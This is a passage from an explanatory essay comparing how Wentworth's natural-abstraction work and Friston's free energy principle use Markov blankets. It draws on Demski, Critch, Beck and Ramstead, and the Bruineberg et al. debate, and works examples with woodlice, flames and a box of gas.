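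Wentworth then raised a doubt about his own reply. He still thought that the boundaries of agents are basically Markov blankets, but he argued that if we know which function of the world is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that we can define a variable without knowing its value, so knowing that skin temperature and lighting form a blanket doesn't tell us where the skin is.

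A small example partly supports both views. Suppose the woodlouse takes one step left or right with equal probability and leaves a scent in the cell it enters. A nerve inside it records the direction correctly nine times in ten, and its skin is equally warm on both sides. Given only the skin's temperature, the nerve and the scent still share 0.53 bits of information. They become independent if the blanket variable also includes the skin's position. So the variable has to include where the animal is, as Wentworth suspected, but we can define it in advance, as Demski said, using a rule for recognising skin in any possible state of the floor.

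According to Demski, Eisenstat was fairly satisfied with Wentworth's reply but thought it lost some useful properties of structural blankets. Demski guessed that these are causal properties. In a causal graph, arrows lead into and out of a blanket, so we can speak of its inputs and outputs, but an arbitrary function of the world has no arrows. A data logger that instantly and perfectly copied the temperature and position of a woodlouse's skin would screen off the inside of the animal as well as the skin does, but warming the logger would not affect the animal the way warming the skin would.

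*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) starts from a similar problem with patterns in cellular automata such as the Game of Life. Two exact copies of a pattern have the same content, so no measure of the information they contain can tell them apart. The paper therefore measures how separate two individuals are by the information they share under interventions, which are changes made to part of the system from outside. An intervention would also distinguish the skin from the logger, but only if we know what it means to change the variable. Raising "the temperature of the skin, wherever it is" could mean heating the woodlouse or carrying it to a warmer cell, and these may have different effects.

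### Critch's boundaries

Demski had aimed the argument mainly at Andrew Critch, who wanted a definition of boundaries that includes inputs and outputs. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines the boundaries of living systems, from single cells to humanity, partly so that people can build AI systems that respect those boundaries.

Critch starts with the complete state of the world at each time step, $W_t$, and assumes that it depends on the past only through the state one step earlier. Four functions of $W_t$ describe the living system and its surroundings. The viscera, $V_t$, are the system's inside. The active boundary, $A_t$, consists of the boundary features that the inside mainly controls, and the passive boundary, $P_t$, consists of those that the surroundings mainly control. The environment, $E_t$, is everything else. Together, the four values determine $W_t$.

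These functions don't have to correspond to fixed regions of space. For the woodlouse, $P_t$ could be the state of its antennae wherever they are, and $E_t$ could include the woodlouse's position on the floor. Eisenstat's argument therefore doesn't apply.

Critch doesn't require the separation to be perfect, and measures leaks in each direction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Infiltration}&=\operatorname*{Agg}_t\; I\big((V_{t+1},A_{t+1});\,E_t\mid V_t,A_t,P_t\big)\\
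\text{Exfiltration}&=\operatorname*{Agg}_t\; I\big((P_{t+1},E_{t+1});\,V_t\mid A_t,P_t,E_t\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

"Agg" stands for a way of combining the time steps, such as the average or the maximum. Infiltration is the information the environment provides about the system's next inside state and actions, beyond what the system's present inside and boundary provide. Suppose a nerve normally copies the state of an antenna, but on one step in ten it instead copies the state of a lamp outside, whose light passes through the shell. If the lamp is on half the time, independently of the antenna, infiltration is 0.05 bits per step.

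This condition avoids the dispute over steady states because it concerns a single step and takes the present state of the inside as known. In the one-way stream of ponds, updated in discrete steps, infiltration and exfiltration are both zero if pond 1 is the inside and pond 2 is the active boundary. If neighbouring ponds mix in both directions, both are zero only if there are two middle ponds, one for each boundary role.

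The time step also restores some of the causal direction that a purely statistical blanket loses. A real data logger takes a moment to copy the skin's state. If we treated the logger as the passive boundary and the skin as part of the environment, the skin's latest state would help predict the woodlouse's next inside state, so infiltration would be positive.

Critch notes that this division is nearly identical to the one in active inference, but he rejects the assumption that organisms minimise free energy, because he thinks many settle for good enough rather than the best possible. His definition instead requires the inside and boundary to follow a decision rule that helps keep the system, including its boundary, in existence. The rule predicts $V_{t+1}$ and $A_{t+1}$ from $V_t$, $A_t$ and $P_t$ alone, so it can be perfectly accurate only if infiltration is zero. A boundary can open without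 being violated, as when two paramecia exchange DNA and each one's own decision rule led it to open up.

Low leakage alone doesn't identify a living system. If we call the entire world the viscera and leave nothing outside, both leaks are zero. The measures also depend on which histories we consider possible. The Game of Life has no randomness, so if we know exactly how it starts, nothing is uncertain, and every way of dividing the grid has zero leakage. Leakage can distinguish a glider's boundary from other divisions only when we consider a range of histories, such as ones in which other patterns collide with the glider, and someone has to choose that range. Critch's definition gives us a way to assess a proposed boundary, but not to find one.

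### Detecting a moving blanket

Jeff Beck also commented on Demski's post, pointing out that blankets can move and that the matter inside them can change. The difficulty with this view is that it allows too many blankets. Suppose each cell in a long row depends on itself and its two neighbours one step earlier. A single cell at a single moment then has a blanket of three parents, three children and four co-parents, and every group of cells has one too.

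Earlier work on the free energy principle narrowed the choice by requiring an object and its blanket to consist of the same elements at all times. Beck and Ramstead consider this requirement both too strict and too lenient. It excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, because the burning material keeps changing, but allows any stretch of the fuse. They propose choosing the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system changes. They acknowledge that this criterion has to come from outside the free energy principle.

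Their algorithm starts from measurements of many small elements over time, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point along a fuse. It assumes that a few hidden variables drive these measurements: $s$ for the environment, $b$ for the blanket and $z$ for the inside of the object. At every time step each element has one of three labels, environment, blanket or object, which determines whether its measurements depend on $s$, $b$ or $z$. For a single object, the hidden variables change according to

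$$
\begin{pmatrix}s_{t+1}\\b_{t+1}\\z_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}=
\begin{pmatrix}A_{ss}&A_{sb}&0\\A_{bs}&A_{bb}&A_{bz}\\0&A_{zb}&A_{zz}\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix}s_t\\b_t\\z_t\end{pmatrix}+\text{constant}+\text{noise}.
$$

The zeros prevent the environment and the inside from influencing each other directly. A similar rule applies to the labels, so an element can pass from the environment to the object only by first becoming part of the blanket.

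The labels, the hidden variables and the numbers in the matrix are all unknown, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. From its current estimate of the hidden variables, it calculates how probable each label is for each element over time. It then uses these probabilities to improve its estimate of the hidden variables, updates the matrix and other parameters, and repeats. The Bayesian method favours models with few dimensions. Because different runs can end in different solutions, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the solution with the highest score. The score is a lower bound on the log probability of the data under the model.

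In this model, $b$ represents "the skin, wherever it is", and the labels specify where that is. The algorithm uses the data to learn a rule for recognising skin, so the modeller doesn't have to supply one. But the modeller does assume that the system contains an object, and sets the maximum number of objects. Because $b$ can respond to both $s$ and $z$, the zeros don't guarantee that the history of $b$ screens off $s$ and $z$ from each other.

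### Types of objects

Beck and Ramstead distinguish two ways for objects to be of the same type. Objects are strongly equivalent if the histories of their blankets have the same probability distribution, and weakly equivalent if only the steady-state distributions match. For example, a mechanical thermostat and a digital one would be strongly equivalent if their readings and the heater's switching followed the same pattern.

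If we can divide a blanket into observations $o$ and actions $a$, the distribution over its history also determines $p(a_t\mid o_{<t})$, the probability of each action given past observations. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the agent's policy. Since the distribution also reflects how the surroundings respond, an object's type depends on where it is. The same thermostat would have a different type in a draughty house, because the temperature would respond differently to the heater.

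### Results on four test systems

Beck and Ramstead tested the algorithm on four simulations. The table gives the labels it found in three of them, including two common solutions for Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which a swinging ball hits a row of hanging balls and makes the one at the far end swing out.

| System | Object | Blanket | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common solution | Moving balls, on either side | Balls in the middle of a collision | Nearly stationary balls |
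| Newton's cradle, second solution | Moving balls on one side | Stationary balls | Moving balls on the other side |
| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back edges of the burning zone | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz system | Path near the left attractor | Transitions between the two | Path near the right attractor |

The cradle had five balls, and between zero and three of them started out of position. An older method, which uses the forces between the balls to look for a static blanket, always found one object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved. In the new algorithm's most common solution, the object disappears on one side and reappears on the other, made of different balls. Most of the time, no ball has the blanket label, although the hidden variable $b$ still has a value.

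The fuse is the best test of a moving blanket, because critics had often cited flames as something the blanket definition could not cover. The researchers simulated 200 flames, measuring each at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments, and the algorithm's labels moved with the flames. When one flame went out partway through, its object label disappeared. Unexpectedly, the environment's hidden variable tracked the flame's position best, while the object's own variable mainly tracked how much heat the flame released. Some runs gave less sensible results, such as labelling the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these had lower scores.

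The Lorenz system is a single moving point with no parts in space to separate, so the labels divide the point's history into phases. Beck and Ramstead interpret this result as a phase transition. The algorithm is evidently not limited to finding physical objects.

In the fourth system, Particle Lenia, particles attract and repel one another until a random arrangement forms something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. The researchers allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It separated the membrane from the nucleus but gave each a new label when its structure changed, so anyone following the same membrane over time would have to combine its labels. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

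These results counter the claim that a blanket can't follow a moving thing, at least in simple simulations. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm finds the right boundaries, since Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by whether they match human intuition. The two don't report how much information the inside and outside still share once the blanket is known, which is what Pearson measured. They also warn against using this version of the algorithm for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels soon become uninformative without new data. In their view, a good label helps an observer predict and compress data but has no deeper metaphysical significance.

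### Cuts that contain no particular object

Eisenstat's argument doesn't affect the telephone theorem, because Wentworth's nested blankets don't have to fit any particular object. We can draw a cut around every node that the woodlouse might reach in ten steps, and further cuts around that one. It doesn't matter that these cuts also enclose bare floor. The direction the woodlouse took is part of the information that may or may not reach the outer layers, for instance through the scent it leaves.

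Motion can, however, change how much information gets through. The woodlouse's warmth loses detail in every layer of air, but if the woodlouse walks out through a cut, the blanket includes the cells it is crossing, and so contains the detailed state of its nerves and gut at that moment. A posted letter can likewise cross a continent without losing a word. When objects move, a distant region may therefore depend on far more than a few numbers.

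The same problem arises when we ask how a mind forms the concept of a particular woodlouse. Its size and markings are nearly the same every time we see it, so they could be a natural latent over our glimpses of it. But to collect those glimpses, we have to follow the animal from cell to cell. Wentworth and Lorell's theory takes the division into parts as given, so for things that move, something else has to supply the division, such as a labelling like Beck and Ramstead's.

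## What the two uses share and where they differ

Beck and Ramstead's labels come from the free energy literature, so we can use them in Wentworth's theory only if "blanket" has compatible meanings in both. Neither Wentworth nor Friston appears to have published a comparison, so we have to infer one from their definitions. Both men rely on the same kind of independence but draw different conclusions from it.

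### What the definitions have in common

Friston's blanket is one of Wentworth's cuts if we use whole histories. Suppose we give each group of states a separate node at every time step, then draw a line with the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. Because of the sparse coupling in Friston's equations, every arrow that crosses the line starts at a sensory or active state, so the blanket of this cut is the history of the states that Friston calls the blanket. This does not hold for the steady-state version of his theory, which uses the blanket states at a single moment.

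Both theories also derive their blankets from local interactions. Bruineberg and colleagues describe an influential simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles move through a viscous fluid and affect one another only at short range. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and traced their parents, children and co-parents, which formed a shell around the eight, like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, given the short-range forces and the density of the particles. By Wentworth's reasoning, we could draw a similar shell around any small clump in the fluid, so the shell is evidence that the interactions are local, but not that the eight particles form a unit.

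Each theory centers on a probability distribution over one side of the blanket, given the blanket. Wentworth's, $P(M_0\mid M_n)$, is over the inside, and Friston's, $p(\eta\mid b)$, is over the outside. This difference matters little to the mathematics because conditional independence is symmetric.

The two theories connect more specifically in the Gaussian systems that Da Costa and colleagues study. There, the state of the blanket changes the mean of the external states but not their variance. That mean, $\hat\eta(b)$, keeps everything the blanket reveals about the outside, so it is a summary in Wentworth's sense. A synchronisation map exists if and only if the average internal state determines $\hat\eta(b)$. Wentworth asks how large such a summary has to be, while Friston asks whether the interior tracks it.

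### Where the definitions differ

| | Wentworth | Friston |
|---|---|---|
| Number of blankets | A long nested sequence that the modeller chooses | One at a time, around a particular thing |
| What is inside | Anything, including empty space | Typically something that maintains itself, such as a cell |
| Division of the blanket | None needed | Sensory and active states |
| Main result | What information survives after many blankets | How the inside relates to what lies beyond one blanket |
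| Interpretation | Information escapes from the inside | The inside infers the outside |

The first difference is smaller than it looks. In *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), a commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues, Friston says that the free energy principle does not single out one blanket or one scale. Cells have blankets, and so do the organs and animals they make up. But he adds that this doesn't make the choice arbitrary, and anyone applying the principle still has to choose one blanket before saying what is inferring what.

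The division into sensory and active states matters more. Bruineberg and colleagues use the knee-jerk reflex to illustrate the problem. Either a doctor's hammer or a motor command from the patient's brain can make neurons in the patient's spine fire, which moves the leg. If the motor command is an internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons, which are its child, and the hammer, which is a co-parent. Under Friston's 2013 rules, the hammer then counts as one of the patient's sensory states, although it is plainly part of the environment. Treating the spinal neurons as internal too doesn't help, because the blanket then includes anyone else who might kick the leg.

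The same graph causes no trouble in Wentworth's theory. A line around the motor command and the spinal neurons also puts the hammer in the blanket, because the hammer's arrow crosses the line, but nobody claims that this blanket belongs to the patient. The problem arises only when a theorist treats the blanket as the boundary of an agent.

### Applying the telephone theorem to a cell

We can test how much the theories share by applying each one's main result to the other's example. Suppose we surround a cell with nested blankets, starting with the history of its surface and continuing outwards through the water. The telephone theorem applies unchanged. It doesn't require a steady state, a division into sensory and active states, or a cell that stays alive.

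The theorem is also relevant to what the cell can do. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth describes agents as optimising the world at a distance. They can influence distant things only through information that persists over that distance, so they have reason to control that information. In Friston's terms, this would limit the effects of active states on remote external states.

Distance can make synchronisation easier. In the earlier example, a cell's surface registered warmth and light but its interior responded only to warmth, so there was no synchronisation map for surroundings that varied with both. Suppose the water is murky, and once we know how warm the surface is, the light at the surface adds no information about conditions a metre away. The surface's summary of the distant water then contains only warmth, which the interior tracks. A map therefore exists for the distant water but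 not for the nearby water.

The data processing inequality, which underlies the telephone theorem, causes a problem for the steady-state version of the free energy principle. If the present surface is a blanket, the interior can't contain more information about the present surroundings than the surface does. Bruineberg and colleagues, drawing on Virgo and colleagues, conclude that such a system can't use memory in its inferences. They argue that the system has to leave its steady state at least temporarily to use memory, so the principle's most interesting applications are in situations where its blankets don't exist.

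The bacterium *E. coli*, one of Wentworth's examples of a simple agent in the AXRP interview, finds sugar by checking whether the concentration is rising as it swims. If so, it keeps going. If not, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. To make the comparison, it keeps a chemical record of recent concentrations on its sensor molecules.

Suppose the water just behind the bacterium is equally likely to contain more or less sugar than the water around it, whatever the present reading, and the record is right nine times in ten. The record and the water behind then share 0.53 bits of information that isn't in the present reading, so the reading alone is not a blanket. We could count the record as part of the surface, but that wouldn't solve the problem for organisms that store their memories deeper inside. Using the surface's whole history as the blanket avoids the problem, because that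 history includes the earlier readings that produced the record.

### Applying the synchronisation claim to a box of gas

Suppose a box of gas stands in a room, surrounded by ten layers of air. Their temperatures at a given moment form a Markov chain, as they could if neighbouring layers exchange heat symmetrically. The temperatures' deviations from their averages are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of one degree, and neighbours have a correlation of 0.9.

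Any of the first nine layers is a blanket between the gas and layer 10. If layer $k$ is $b$ degrees too warm, the gas is on average $0.9^k b$ degrees too warm, and layer 10 is $0.9^{10-k}b$ degrees too warm. A synchronisation map therefore exists for each of these blankets:

$$\sigma_k(\mu)=0.9^{\,10-2k}\,\mu.$$

The claim that the inside encodes a belief about the outside therefore carries over, even though the inside is only a box of gas. The belief depends on the blanket, however. The table shows the belief about layer 10 that the gas encodes when it is one degree too warm, calculated with Da Costa and colleagues' construction.

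| Blanket | Believed deviation of layer 10 (degrees) | Standard deviation of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Layer 5 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Layer 9 | 2.32 | 0.44 |
| Correct estimate from the gas alone | 0.35 | 0.94 |

With layer 9 as the blanket, the belief is badly wrong and overconfident. The map translates between averages, and the gas is one degree too warm on average only when layer 9 is 2.6 degrees too warm. In any single case, the extra degree is more likely to come from random variation closer to the gas. A blanket drawn tightly around the gas gives a nearly correct belief, which is a reason for Friston to place blankets at the surfaces of things, but the modeller still chooses the blanket. The telephone theorem doesn't depend on that choice, since the gas and layer 10 share 0.09 bits whichever layers we call blankets.

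The transfer mostly fails for Wentworth's own blankets for a gas, which are snapshots at successive times. In his commentary, Friston gives the present, which separates the past from the future, as an example of a Markov blanket. But Bruineberg and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Friston, Da Costa and Parr say that such blankets are not blankets of the steady-state density. So Wentworth's snapshots are Markov blankets, but the steady-state argument doesn't apply to them, because it relies on internal and blanket states that return to typical values after a disturbance, and each snapshot happens only once.

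A map between snapshots can still exist. Suppose a box of gas is isolated, and we treat its state at noon as external, its state at one o'clock as the blanket and its state at five o'clock as internal. The energy is the same at all three times, so a map from the energy at five to the energy at noon leaves the number unchanged. This map restates Wentworth's deterministic constraint and doesn't make the gas at five o'clock an observer of the gas at noon.

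*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (Seth, Korbak and Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one. Its example is the Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed. An outside observer can interpret the governor as a model of its environment, but the governor doesn't have a model that it uses to make inferences. The paper suggests crediting a system with having a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. By this standard, the gas is at most a model of the room, because ordinary heat conduction already predicts everything the gas does.

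### Pearl blankets, Friston blankets and the replies

The two transfer tests used the conditional independence that a blanket provides, without assuming that the blanket marks the edge of a real thing. Bruineberg and colleagues similarly distinguish a "Pearl blanket" from a "Friston blanket". They compare a Pearl blanket to a contour line on a map, which helps the reader but doesn't correspond to a line on the ground. A Friston blanket is supposed to be more like a river, which the map shows because it exists. They associate Pearl blankets with "inference with a model", in which a scientist or organism uses a model to estimate something hidden. Friston blankets belong to "inference within a model", in which a boundary in the model is supposed to identify the agent doing the inferring.

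Their main argument is that conditional independence depends on the model. In the knee-jerk example, the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. If we add these steps to the graph, the hammer is no longer directly connected to the spinal neurons and drops out of their blanket. The available data also limit the choice of graph, since a brain scan that averages over large groups of neurons can't support a model of individual ones. Anyone who wants to use a blanket to find a physical boundary must therefore justify the graph first, and once they have done so, the blanket may add little.

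In his commentary, Friston replies that the two kinds of blanket are the same mathematical object, used for static graphs in Pearl's work and for systems that change over time in Friston's. He also says he does use blankets to model the real boundaries of living systems.

Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, agrees that the mathematical object is the same. He compares it to the number 1, which is the same number among the natural numbers, where nothing lies between 1 and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He disagrees about what blankets represent, because he regards all scientific models as useful fictions. On his view, a blanket around an organism is a model of its boundary, which researchers can test against data and improve. He therefore sees no deep difference between inference with a model and inference within one.

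In *The Emperor Is Naked*, a response to all 35 commentaries on their article, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) still reject the claim that Pearl and Friston blankets are the same. They argue that a Pearl blanket is only a statement about conditional independence, whereas a Friston blanket adds assumptions about a steady state and about which states influence which. They also point out that there are several ways to extend conditional independence to systems that change over time. And they deny that their distinction is simply between fictions and real things, since a researcher could treat either kind of blanket as a fiction or as real.

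The mathematics supports both sides in part. For whole histories, Friston's blanket is an ordinary Markov blanket in a graph unrolled in time, as he and Ramstead maintain. But this establishes only the independence, not that the present surface is a blanket or that the blanket is the boundary of an agent. Most of the philosophical claims that Bruineberg and colleagues criticise need at least one of these. Seth and colleagues suggest that researchers start with a blanket as a tool and gradually add details of the actual mechanism, such as how a cell builds its membrane. A claim about a real boundary would then rest on those details as well as the blanket.

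### Wentworth's graph and the observer

Wentworth's blankets are Pearl blankets in that a modeller can draw them anywhere, without following the edge of any object. But the arrows in his graph are meant to represent physical influence, so he is a realist about the graph, though not about any particular blanket in it. This makes the criticism that blankets depend on the model less damaging to him. Redrawing the graph of the knee-jerk reflex in more detail changes which variables are in a blanket, whereas a finer graph of the air around a toaster just has more layers.

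It is less clear what Wentworth's probabilities describe, because they may reflect an observer's uncertainty rather than physics. In the AXRP interview, Filan asked how anything could be uncertain if the laws of physics are deterministic. Wentworth answered that people measure the world imprecisely, so many different states produce the same observation. He gave the example of billiard balls, where each collision roughly doubles any error. If someone misjudges a ball's position by a nanometre, the error exceeds five centimetres after 26 collisions. An observer who could measure every ball perfectly would lose no information.

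This raises the question of whether natural abstractions depend on the observer. For a gas, a mind that cares about the position of a single molecule ends up with the same summary as people who care about the gas's large-scale behaviour. Without extremely precise measurements, chaos soon leaves that mind no better able to predict the molecule's position than someone who knows only the gas's pressure, temperature and volume.

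Wentworth has agreed that observers who can detect different things may end up with different summaries. This weakens the claim that very different minds share concepts, though perhaps not by much. People can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it, and other capable minds could extend their senses in similar ways. Wentworth also expects such minds to learn new abstractions whenever they need them. Whether they would converge closely enough to understand one another is an empirical question.

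Like Friston on blankets, Wentworth denies that there is a single correct way to divide up the world but says that the world still restricts the choice. This claim is informative only if they can show how strong the restriction is. Wentworth's simulated network offers some evidence, since the leading parts of a summary hardly changed when he chose a different target. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm offers some for blankets because it uses data to compare possible divisions, though different runs sometimes settled on different ones.

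### Agents and rocks

Natural abstractions researchers have said little about Friston's blankets directly. Demski's post *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* says that Bruineberg and colleagues criticise Friston's use of them competently. Demski also said, in a conversation reproduced in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, that active inference "makes the same Markov-blanket mistake" as other attempts to define boundaries. That remark rested on the argument about moving agents, which Demski later withdrew.

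In the AXRP interview, Wentworth discusses related questions without addressing Friston's theory. He says that physics contains no fundamental barrier between an agent and its environment, and that the boundary is where an abstraction interacts with the rest of the world. He also wants a method for working out an organism's model of the world from its chemistry. Friston's synchronisation map might be such a method, because it translates internal states into beliefs about external ones. But it also assigns beliefs to a box of gas, so identifying the systems whose beliefs matter requires something else.

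*Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets*, a 2026 post from the MATS research programme, tries to explain agency using active inference. It leaves out the mathematics, which the author thinks makes the theory less clear, and uses blankets to describe how an agent exchanges information with the world. In this account, a goal is a strong expectation that the agent has to make true by acting. For example, people expect to be well fed, and eat to make that happen. The account also covers some kinds of self-deception. A person who expects to be successful might protect that expectation by applying to a prestigious university, or by deciding that its courses are dull and so avoiding the risk of rejection.

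The author then admits that a rock also has a clear boundary, which usually lasts longer than a living thing's. One possible solution is to require that an agent's blanket let through more information than a rock's but less than would make it indistinguishable from noise. The author finds this unsatisfying because people are also parts of larger agents, such as families and companies, and no sharp line separates them. Another weakness of the proposal is that a window lets through far more information than a rock does but is no more of an agent.

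One reader replied that a rock's boundary isn't especially robust. A hammer blow can destroy the rock, whereas an injured person usually survives, because people act to keep their internal states within certain limits. This is a better way to tell people from rocks, but it relies on what a system does to preserve its blanket, so having a blanket is not enough. The rock isn't a problem for Wentworth's theory. It is a good example of a natural abstraction, because its shape and position are relevant to distant observers while the vibrations of its atoms mostly are not.
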